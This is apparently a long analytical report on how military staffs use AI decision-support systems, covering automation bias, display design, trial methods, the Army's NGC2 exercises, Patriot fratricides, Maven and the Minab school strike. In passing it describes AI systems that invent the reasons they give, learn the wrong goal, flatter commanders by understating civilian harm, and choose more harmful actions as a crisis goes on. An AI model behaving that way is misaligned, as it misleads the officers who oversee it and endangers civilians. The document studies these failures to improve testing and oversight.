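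An explanation may discourage checking. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes an experiment in which participants could check the software's advice with a calculator for a small penalty. Those with the more transparent software checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Participants checked more, and rejected more of the wrong advice, when a decision carried a higher financial risk. In a study of whether operators should choose the level of detail themselves, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) also note that transparency usually improves accuracy but can bias people towards agreeing with the advice.

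### Busy users, two-way explanations and language models

Newer research suggests that explanations can do harm when people are multitasking. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators perform several cockpit-type tasks at once. Software estimated their workload and could take over a task, either with the aviator's consent or automatically. The study compared displays that explained what the software was doing and why with displays that did not.

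Explanations increased workload (an effect of 0.35) and reduced the aviators' understanding of the situation (0.29). Asking for consent had a larger effect on understanding (0.58) and also improved trust. Vogl and colleagues recommend asking for consent and hiding explanations until the user wants them or the phase of the task requires them.

The students probably gained from explanations because they judged one recommendation at a time and had nothing else to do, whereas the aviators had to take attention from other tasks to read the explanations. A planner comparing courses of action before a battle is more like the students, and a commander during the battle is more like the aviators, although neither experiment tested command decisions.

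By 2018 Jessie Chen and colleagues had extended their model so that the person also explains goals and reasons to the system. For instance, if a plan depends on three constraints, an officer with better intelligence can tell the system to drop one. At the river, the commander could correct the assumption that nobody needs the South bridge.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulated this kind of exchange as an officer and an AI system judged whether an attack would be proportionate. In the simulation, trust in the AI first grew and then collapsed under high uncertainty. No people took part, so this result follows from the model's equations and is not evidence of how officers would react.

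The students' display showed the software's real calculation, including its mistakes. Language models can make up the reasons they give, so a headquarters should build the displayed explanation from stored reports and recorded calculations. The language model can shorten that explanation but should not invent reasons.

### Displaying uncertainty

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compares two ways of showing a system's confidence in a target's identity. The researchers simulated a battle on a tactical map and paused it at decision points to test what users understood. One design printed the probabilities on a label beside each target. The other used a dot that users had to hover over to read the details. The labels gave users better awareness because they saw all the probabilities without having to look for them. The sample was small and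 the study compared only these two designs, but the result makes sense for a headquarters, where few people have time to search a map for hidden numbers.

Stating the system's confidence may not improve decisions. In the experiment with 131 students, about half also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that "highly" meant a 90 per cent chance of being right and "somewhat" a 60 per cent chance. The labels brought no overall benefit. When the software was highly confident, the students accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. When it was somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of both.

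An earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter had a better result with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. The system's low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots who always rejected it were right 75 per cent of the time. The students would have done badly by always rejecting "somewhat confident" advice, because the advice they received with that label was right 60 per cent of the time. Before an army teaches officers how to react to a low-confidence label, it should find out how often advice with that label is wrong.

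Greater trust is a poor goal for these displays. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that operators' trust rose with transparency, but did not rise further when the display also showed uncertainty. This result does not justify hiding uncertainty, because a commander should trust doubtful advice less.

### What surveys and analyst trials measure

Surveys measure how people feel about AI advice more easily than how well they use it. In a study discussed in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), people answered questions about strikes based on analysis by AI or by humans. According to a reader's summary on the site, respondents' preference for human analysts weakened when the scenario included more of the source data behind the AI's assessment. Approval of strikes also rose with vengefulness towards the adversary. A higher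 approval rate could therefore reflect better evidence, more vengefulness or both, and does not show whether people would notice a wrong target.

In a study by Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), four Brazilian Air Force image analysts averaged 8 out of 10 on a test about identifying electronic equipment. They used only the manual and took 26.5 minutes. A language model connected to the same manual also scored 8, in 7.1 minutes. The analysts then wrote a target report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7, so they would probably welcome help.

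None of the analysts used the AI system, so the trial did not measure reliance. A later trial should measure it and also compare which questions the analysts and the model get wrong. They can correct each other if they miss different questions, but if they miss the same ones, the analysts will probably find the model's wrong answers convincing.

### Comparing five remedies

Designers and trainers have several ways to reduce misuse, and each one takes something from the commander or the staff.

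| Remedy | How it could work at the river | Error it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a view first | The commander writes down an estimate before seeing the system's | Anchoring on the machine's answer | A minute or two, and the commander's own view can become an anchor |
| Show rival options | The screen lists an assault, a deception and a supply column | Settling on one explanation too early | More to read |
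| State what would change the assessment | The screen names the reports that would justify moving the reserve | Keeping an assessment after the facts change | Preparation by the staff |
| Ask for confirmation | The commander must confirm that demolition cancels the counterattack | Careless approval | Delay, and people may learn to click without reading |
| Train on failures | Decoys fool the system during an exercise | Trust that the system has not earned | Training time before the battle |

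Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking about a problem before giving it to an AI system, although they have not tested this. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which some participants had to assess the situation for themselves as well as use the advice. This took more effort, but they found the work less frustrating and thought they performed better, though self-assessment is weak evidence of performance. Thinking first should take commanders little time, since experienced fire officers usually recognised a situation in less than a minute.

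The Navy's experiment gives some support to showing rival explanations, but it could not separate the effect of the evidence list from that of the other panels. None of these studies directly tested stating what would change an assessment. The practical advantage of doing so is that staff can identify this information during planning, so the commander only needs to recognise such a report when it arrives.

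The best evidence for asking for the user's consent comes from the aviators, who understood the situation much better when the software did so. However, they were agreeing to hand over a task, not approving a plan. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes another kind of prompt, which appeared when participants' trust was misplaced and told them to take their time and check the display. The researchers could time these prompts because they knew how reliable the advice was. A headquarters doesn't know that, so it would have to show them when the stakes are high instead, such as when it could lose a bridge.

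Training may help with many decisions at once. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets can learn to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. Wilcox and Metcalf would have planners "break" models in training to see where they fail. Johnston, Paris and Smith proposed a similar use for the Navy's display in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, a 1999 plan for the last TADMUS experiment. They suggested replaying each scenario after the team had played it and pausing at the difficult moments. Such training should also include plenty of correct advice, because officers who see only failures may learn to reject all advice.

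### When checks cost time and more information makes decisions worse

All these remedies could slow a headquarters down. A commander who spends 15 minutes on each proposal can handle four an hour. A three-minute check on every proposal would cut that to about 3.3, while checking only one in four would add just three minutes to the hour those four take. The delay is therefore acceptable if the commander reserves checks for decisions whose consequences would be serious or hard to reverse. A new route for a supply convoy can go through without a check, but the demolition of a bridge should not.

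*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites research by Eppler and Mengis showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Matei and Reed want software to condense what units report and give each commander only what that commander needs. Their example is a Ukrainian captain who sees a clean display with one important alert and orders a strike.

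Their warning against clutter is sound, but the example also shows the risk of removing information. The software flags heat signatures in a ravine as a possible artillery staging point, and the captain acts without looking at the other reports. If the signatures came from something else, a clean display would have made the mistake more likely. Deciding what to remove requires a judgement about what matters, and the commander may never learn what the software left out.

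A better test for each item is whether it could change the decision. Items that pass should stay visible, since people may overlook what they have to search for. The rest can be hidden behind a button, which would also avoid the extra work that explanations gave the aviators. At the river, the system could reduce five social media posts of the same video to one line, so the commander has less to read, and use the space to warn of possible decoys, which are a better reason to doubt the radar.

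Sometimes there is no time for even a short check. If enemy tanks are already on the bridge, the commander has to rely on limits and triggers set beforehand, and on what they learned in training about the system's failures.

### Displaying the two-thirds threshold

Given the staff's estimates of how the division would fare with the reserve in each position, the reserve should move north if the estimated probability of a northern attack rises above two thirds, and south if it falls below one third. The screen could show this as a line from 0 to 1 with three zones, labelled South, Centre and North. A marker at 0.52 would sit in the Centre zone, so the commander could see that the recommendation is to wait and how far the probability would have to move to change it.

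A bar through the marker should run from 0.40 to 0.75, the range produced by different assumptions about decoys. The top of the bar reaches into the North zone, but the belief passes two thirds only if an enemy attacking at South would use decoys less than about one time in seven. The screen should state that condition, because an intelligence officer who knows this enemy can argue more usefully about how often it would use decoys than about the 0.52 figure.

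Below the line, the system could list the reports that would and would not move the reserve.

| Next report | New belief in North | Position of the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers are unloading bridge sections at North | 0.88 | North |
| A second radar of the same type also counts 60 vehicles | 0.56 | Centre |
| Jamming blinds the drone before it finishes its search | 0.52 | Centre |
| The drone searches the roads to North and finds no bridging vehicles | 0.20 | South |

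The boundaries between the zones are estimates too, so the commander should be able to change the staff's figures and see how the boundaries move. The screen should also show the chances of both success and failure, such as a 70 per cent chance of holding the river and a 30 per cent chance of losing it. Wood and colleagues warn that how information is framed can undermine judgement, and a commander who sees only the chance of holding the river may feel safer than one who sees only the chance of losing it.

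The system could ask the commander for an estimate before revealing its own. If the commander enters 0.60, both estimates fall in the Centre zone and there is no need to spend time on the difference. If the commander enters 0.75, the two estimates lead to different moves, and the system should point to the assumption most likely to explain the difference, which is whether the enemy uses decoys. If the commander still decides to send the brigade north, the system should ask the commander to confirm only that the enemy is unlikely to see the brigade leave and switch the attack to South.

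## Testing commander and system together

A screen that marks the two-thirds threshold correctly could still leave the division worse off, for instance if the staff trusted the marker and stopped looking for bridging vehicles. Testing the software alone cannot reveal this harm, because it comes from how people use the screen.

Suppose a system makes the right recommendation for 80 of 100 test decisions, and the staff gets 75 right without it. If the staff accepts every recommendation, it gets 80 right. If it accepts all 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 15 right ones, it gets 65 right, which is worse than working without the system. If it rejects 3 right recommendations but finds the right answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong, it gets 89 right. Testing the system alone would give a score of 80 in all three cases.

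Software also changes what the staff does. An analyst who no longer plots reports by hand may have more time to think about them, or may stop noticing when one is odd. Pfaff's measures of fit therefore cover people, software and data together, and the fit needs to be better than the enemy's but not perfect.

### Pfaff's measures of fit

In his monograph, Pfaff groups the measures under three functions. Representation is the picture of the situation, inference is the explanations that people and software draw from it, and adaptation is how they turn explanations into decisions and correct them afterwards.

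| Function | Measure | What testers could check at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Fidelity: the picture is accurate and has the right level of detail | Whether the map matches the umpires' record of where units were |
| Representation | Efficiency and survivability: the system needs little power and bandwidth and gives off few signals | Whether it runs on local computers, and how easily the enemy detects it |
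| Representation | Anomaly detection: the system flags unusual events | How many it catches and how many false alarms it raises |
| Representation | Uncertainty: the system shows the limits of what it knows | Whether the screen says that no working sensor has covered South since 09:35 |
| Representation | Intelligibility: the output helps people understand | Whether officers can explain what the 60 vehicles might mean |
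| Inference | Plausibility: an explanation accounts for the evidence | How well "assault at North" explains the missing bridging vehicles |
| Inference | Coherence: it contradicts neither itself nor existing knowledge | Whether it agrees with the terrain and enemy doctrine |
| Inference | Contextual fit: it uses the variables that matter now | Whether it takes account of today's jamming |
| Inference | Action-guiding value: it supports a timely decision without overcommitting | Whether it justifies moving the reserve |
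| Adaptation | Output quality: the decisions are appropriate, correct and timely | Whether orders go out before the enemy can cross |
| Adaptation | Feedback responsiveness: the system learns from results | How soon the map changes after a drone exposes decoys |
| Adaptation | Reassessment: people and software reconsider options and goals | Whether the staff asks if the counterattack still makes sense |

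For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines two simpler measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the system catches:

Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When 20 of 1,000 reports were deceptive, the deception detector raised 67 alarms, of which 18 were correct. Its precision is 18 ÷ 67, or 0.27, its recall is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.90, and its F1 is 0.41. A more cautious detector that raised only 8 alarms, 6 of them correct, would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.43. Its F1 would be higher even though it would miss 14 of the 20 deceptions. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so an army that fears a missed deception more than a false alarm should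 set a minimum for recall and look at the two numbers separately.

Several of the other measures rely on human judgement. Pfaff would score plausibility by having people list the competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening, and rate how far each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. Action-guiding value depends on how sure a commander wants to be before acting, which Pfaff concedes may be subjective. Intelligibility depends partly on whether officers think the output led them to effective action.

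Such ratings can rise just because officers like the system. The War College player who said "The machine said it was okay" might well have rated the machine's plan plausible. People outside the headquarters should therefore score the explanations too, and umpires should compare them with the truth after the exercise.

Pfaff wants commanders and staffs to repeat the scoring in every decision cycle and watch the trend, because a system that fits on the first day may not fit on the fifth. That seems practical in an exercise, where observers can do the scoring, but less so in a battle. He proposes the measures without setting pass marks or reporting a trial, and most of them still need a testable definition.

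### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Pfaff assesses the quality of a decision using eight criteria borrowed from Douglas Peters and colleagues, who evaluated the Commander Support Environment, a set of tools that combined sensor data with field reports.

| Criterion | Question | The decision to keep the reserve in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Does it suit the situation and the commander's intent? | It keeps the counterattack possible |
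| Correctness | Does it agree with the facts on the ground? | Only the umpires know where the enemy really is |
| Timeliness | Does it come early enough to matter? | The brigade can still reach either crossing |
| Completeness | Did the staff consider everything relevant? | It allowed for decoys at North and jamming at South |
| Relevance | Does it serve the mission? | It helps the division hold the river |
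| Confidence | How sure is the commander? | The commander puts the chance of an attack at North at 0.60 |
| Outcome consistency | Did the result match the aim? | Nobody knows until the battle is over |
| Criticality | How much does it contribute to success? | A misplaced reserve could lose the river |

Peters and colleagues warned that these criteria are of little use to an assessor who does not know the context and the reasons for a decision. Someone unaware of the 06:00 order might penalize the central position as hesitation. A decision record would give the assessor those reasons.

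The criteria can also conflict, because a good decision can turn out badly. The staff estimate that the division would hold the river 70 per cent of the time with the reserve in the centre and 61 per cent with it at North. If two identical divisions each fought one battle, one with each plan, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that only the division with the worse plan would hold.

By the usual statistical standards, testers comparing such choices by counting victories would need more than 400 battles with each one to reliably detect a difference of nine percentage points in win rate. Most armies can run only a handful of large exercises, so assessors have to judge decisions mainly by what the headquarters knew, or could have found out, at the time.

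### Freezing an exercise to measure awareness

Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situational awareness described earlier, also devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure them. Testers stop a simulation at unpredictable moments and blank the screens. Participants then answer questions from memory, and testers compare their answers with the true state of the simulation.

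To cover all three levels, testers at 10:10 could ask the commander where the reserve is (perception), why the division needs the South bridge (comprehension), and how soon a column now passing the road junction could reach North (projection). They should also ask when a working sensor last covered South. A survey about confidence in the display would probably not reveal that an officer wrongly believed South was empty.

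SAGAT tests memory, so a commander who knows where to find the ammunition figures but hasn't memorised them will score badly. Players can also infer from the questions what the testers consider important, and may start studying for the next freeze. A large pool of questions and irregular timing reduce this problem. The questions also need to suit each officer's role, because a supply planner does not need to know what the intelligence chief knows.

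Evaluators can pause a simulated command post to question officers about the situation, but not a field exercise with thousands of soldiers and moving tanks. There, observers can ask short questions while the officers work, but the questions distract them and the answers remain visible on their screens. Even a commander who understands the situation well enough to answer every question correctly may still choose badly.

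### A sound trial, step by step

Before the trial, testers should write down what they will measure and what result would count against the system. They should recruit several staffs and have each fight two battles of similar difficulty, one with the system and one with its normal tools. Half the staffs should start with the system, since people improve with practice. Testers should also vary which battle is fought with the system, in case one battle is easier. Every staff needs proper training on both sets of tools, or the trial will mostly measure familiarity.

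The test should also include a free-thinking opposing commander who can change plans, knows roughly what a real enemy would know about the system, and has a reason to deceive it. Ideally, as in the RAID experiments, the opposing players should not know whether the staff they face is using the system.

Testers should cut the headquarters off without warning halfway through the test, then compare its staff with one that never had the system. If the staff that lost the system does worse, the system has created a dependence that the enemy can exploit. Testers should also test restoring the link, because headquarters that issued different orders while out of contact must work out which ones still apply.

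Testers should also plant errors whose correct answers they know, such as a wrong bridge weight limit, one convoy counted twice, or a recommendation that breaks an earlier order. Some correct advice should look surprising, so that a staff cannot do well by rejecting everything odd. Testers can then count how often the staff accepts and rejects both correct and wrong advice. They need to plant many errors, because a staff that catches 20 out of 20 could still miss as many as 14 per cent in the long run, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

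The exercise should last several days, with shift changes and orders that replace earlier ones. In a two-hour test, evaluators could easily miss summaries that drop an order or models that choose more harmful actions as a crisis goes on.

Finally, the scorers should not know which decisions involved AI. Someone should rewrite all the plans in the same format, because polished prose could reveal that a language model was used. The scorers should first judge each decision without seeing how the battle ended.

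Each test needs more than one scorer. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on AI-run examinations, reviews evidence that expert graders disagree with each other and with their own earlier marks. In one computing study, 28 graders who shared the same marking guide showed almost no agreement. Military judges may do better, but the army should check by having several of them score the same decisions, and by repeating a few decisions without telling them.

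### What the Ivy Sting exercises tested

The US Army has been testing a new command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), in a long series of exercises. The system puts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors behind one interface, built around the defence company Anduril's Lattice software, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

The series began in September 2025 with Ivy Sting 1, in which the 4th Infantry Division used the system's new artillery software to fire a howitzer. The division attacked one target with the new software and one with its 1995 predecessor, according to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025). In practice runs a few days earlier, soldiers had spent more than two hours fixing a fault in how the old software counts days. The new software was ready before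 the crew had finished digging in the gun.

This is useful evidence that the new software sets up faster, but it is little evidence about command decisions, because the staff did not have several units to choose from when firing. Officials told Breaking Defense that they were validating the system, not stressing it. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said that no single criterion defined success or failure. That is reasonable for a first test, but without a criterion, testers can call almost any result a success.

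A test of speed can miss security flaws. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reported that an internal Army memo of 5 September 2025 called the prototype "very high risk". Any authorised user could open all the applications and data regardless of clearance, and the system did not log what users did. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. The division fired its howitzer through the new software ten days after the memo.

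Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and the Army's chief information officer said it was part of the process for finding and reducing such weaknesses. Palantir, another contractor, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, told Washington Technology that the fix was to switch on features Lattice already had (*Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025). Axios reports that by August 2026 every application went through code scans and risk assessments, and monitoring tools had automatically isolated one that behaved oddly. The missing log also matters for testing, because testers need a record of what each officer saw and clicked to establish who relied on what.

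Later exercises were harder. In Ivy Sting 4, in early 2026, a simulated jammer cut a cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud computers. The squadron kept tracking the battle locally, found the jammer without a satellite feed and attacked it with mortars, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). Its commander said data flowed both ways again once the link returned. In May, Ivy Mass added a live opposing force and a red team that used cyber and electronic attacks. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) lists goals for the exercise that include faster decisions, less mental load and better availability of critical systems, but not better decisions.

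About 10,000 soldiers took part in the largest test, Project Convergence Capstone 6, over ten days in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. They faced a regiment based there that plays the enemy, and simulations added more units and network traffic. Borgeson (2026) reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that more than 100 assessors collected data, which analysts used to judge how mature each technology was. More complete models of a degraded network were not yet ready.

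An outside reporter watched four days of the exercise for DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). Soldiers found the live location tracking and some AI applications useful. They also described faults of the kind that field exercises are good at finding: hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications lacked data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

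The table compares these exercises and some earlier trials with the steps of a sound trial. A dash means that published accounts don't mention that step.

| Trial | Same people with and without the system | Thinking enemy | Lost communications | Planted errors | Long run | Blind scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Enemy players did not know which side they faced |
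| Navy display (TADMUS) | Yes | – | – | – | – | Partly, by comparison with independent experts |
| Air Force DASH | No, people against software | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ivy Sting 1 | One target with each tool | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ivy Sting 4 | – | Simulated jammer | Yes | – | More than two weeks | – |
| Ivy Mass | – | Yes | Cyber and electronic attacks | – | – | – |
| Capstone 6 | – | Yes | Partly, through real faults | – | Ten days | – |

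The table's column for planted errors is empty, so none of its trials measured how often a staff under attack catches its system's mistakes. Students in the laboratory experiments received wrong advice a quarter of the time, but those experiments had no enemy and no headquarters.

The Army moved to extend the system without waiting for such a test. On 29 July, the day Capstone 6 ended, it announced that it was ready to extend the system to more units, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). It had picked Anduril to lead the shared data layer the month before. The division-scale validation was still to come at that point, according to DVIDS (2026), a US military news service. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that III Armored Corps is getting only the communications and computing layers at first, while I Corps, which covers the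 Pacific, was to start receiving the full system in October. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, reports that the I Corps commander told reporters the pace depends on resources.

A gradual rollout lets the Army easily run the missing comparison. Headquarters that don't yet have the software could fight the same simulated battles as those that do, then fight again after receiving it.

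### Average accuracy and consistency

A trial also has to establish whether a usually accurate system is right every time it matters. Suppose testers write 100 groups of four similar questions and a model gets 97 per cent of the 400 answers right. Its 12 mistakes could all fall in three groups, leaving 97 groups without an error, or in 12 different groups, leaving only 88. The average is the same, but in the first case the army can find the weak subjects and avoid using the model for them.

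Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. This is a reason for caution about using a language model to read a map or count vehicles in a photograph. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the figures do not predict error rates in staff work.

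The chance of at least one error grows with each proposal a model checks in a day, as it does with each step an agent takes. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time has about a 22 per cent chance of checking 50 proposals without a mistake. Testers should put the same question in several wordings, on different days and after long sessions. They should report how often every answer was right, not just how often the answers agreed, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

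### Purchasing standards and training

IAPS proposes that the Pentagon buy only decision support systems that resist manipulation and reliably follow the intent of commanders and operators. Suppliers might also have to provide readable reasoning that reflects how the system reached its answer, and disclose where nobody can interpret the system. These aims are sensible, but a buyer needs a way to test whether a system meets each one.

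A red team can test resistance to manipulation. To test whether the system keeps to the commander's intent, testers can give it an order in the morning and check whether its proposals still follow that order the next day. Readable reasoning is harder to verify, but testers can remove the report that the system cites as decisive and run the system again. If the recommendation and its stated confidence don't change, the report was probably not the real reason. To test declared limits, testers can try the system just inside and just outside them. The contract should also require the logs that the first NGC2 prototype lacked.

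A single test before purchase goes out of date quickly. Washington Technology reports that NGC2's developers planned to spend three weeks on each version before putting it in the field. A version that passes a trial in May could therefore be several versions behind by July. An army could test every update with the same set of planted errors and repeated questions, and repeat the full trial with a staff after major changes.

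IAPS would train three groups to recognise how these systems fail: the operators, the commanders who rely on the output, and the technical staff who maintain them. Operators need practice with planted errors. Technical staff need to spot a system that has learned the wrong goal, such as favouring low-value targets because they are easier to confirm. Commanders need to know that a system's answers may be skewed towards what they want to hear, for example by understating civilian harm that would complicate a mission. A simple drill is to ask the system a leading question, such as "North is the main attack, isn't it?", then ask a neutral version in a new session and compare the answers.

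All three groups also need to practise without the system. Pfaff compares the danger of not doing so to that faced by prehistoric hunters who learned that a gazelle herd needs only a few males and killed the largest ones. The animals became smaller until the herd could no longer feed the hunters. An army that hands all its map work to software may similarly save time for years while it loses the officers who could notice a mistake. At Capstone 6, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps beside their tablets because they were still learning to use the new system. Units should keep doing this after they have learned it, because updating a map by hand preserves the skill and the whiteboard still works when the network is down.

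## What use in war has shown

The public evidence from war consists mainly of investigations of a few disasters and claims by the armies and companies involved. Armies keep most of their records secret. War also lacks the umpires who, in an exercise, know the right answers and can count how often a staff catches its system's mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American air defence system Patriot twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 it hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April it destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. Like newer systems, though, it labelled what the radar detected and left a small crew very little time to disagree.

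A British board of inquiry reconstructed the loss of the Tornado, and the defence ministry published the board's findings in 2004. The software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not send a valid reply to the battery's electronic query, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired to protect themselves. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

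The crew knew little about the earlier decisions behind that label. Engineers had written the classification rules broadly enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the threat from Iraq justified much narrower rules. Training had concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or recognising false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw only part of the air picture.

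There were so many friendly flights that a mistake was likely. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be for friendly aircraft.

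A different error led a Patriot battery to shoot down the F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the operators were reacting to a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to readiness, intending only to prepare them, and did not predict that the system, which was set to fire automatically, would fire.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. It asked for better identification of friendly aircraft, a shared air picture and more control for operators, supported by new software, displays and training. It did not propose removing the automation, which had performed well against the real ballistic missiles. The Army later designed a software release to distinguish types of target more reliably. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist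 who worked on Patriot for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that training had lagged behind the technical repairs. Crews still relied heavily on routine drills, but recognizing when the system has mislabeled a target takes experience of unusual cases.

### How Maven spread

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter against the work, and Palantir took over, according to the news programme Democracy Now!

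The US military first publicly linked Maven to individual strikes in February 2024, after American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The Iraqi government said the strikes had also hit civilian sites.

By May 2025 the Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users, according to the head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. The Pentagon's AI chief now says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version for Allied Command Operations, which directs the alliance's operations. The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, making it one of the fastest in NATO's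 history.

Wide adoption is evidence that headquarters want the system, but it doesn't show that the system's output is right. Although replacing up to ten systems with one saves staff from retyping data, it also gives them fewer chances to notice conflicts between systems. If every user relies on the same store of knowledge, an old error in it reaches all of them.

Few accuracy figures are public. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, and the figures cover only object recognition in images, which is one of the things Maven does.

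### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was reportedly the first in which US forces used AI on a large scale to select targets.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's role in the war on Iran at a Palantir conference on 12 March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said it combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. This is an official's account, given at an event held by Maven's supplier, and it covers the system's functions but not its results.

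Press accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the model, Anthropic's Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference matters for responsibility because a model that summarises files about a site already on a list has less influence than one that adds the site to the list, although a summary that omits a doubt can have the same effect.

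### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media gave a total of 168, which a local prosecutor later reduced to 156.

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Munitions experts identified remnants found there as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war. US officials told reporters in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible. President Trump blamed Iran. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but he called the site an active base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and did not accept responsibility.

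The school had once been part of a naval base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had gained its own entrances by early 2016. Reuters found years of photographs of pupils online, a local business listing, and playground markings on recent satellite images. The correct information was public, so this mistake did not require enemy deception.

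In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

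Senior officers may have had a more direct warning. According to a CNN report summarised in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*, they received messages that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway. If this is right, the headquarters knew that an assumption behind its earlier decisions had become doubtful, but its process did not require it to reopen them. If target records had expired when their imagery reached a certain age, nobody could have approved the strike until an analyst had renewed the record.

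### Did AI contribute to the strike?

In March, AI did not seem to be to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound had probably been on a Central Command list for years. They blamed analysts who had missed changes in the images or failed to record the school. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can read far more public material than people can.

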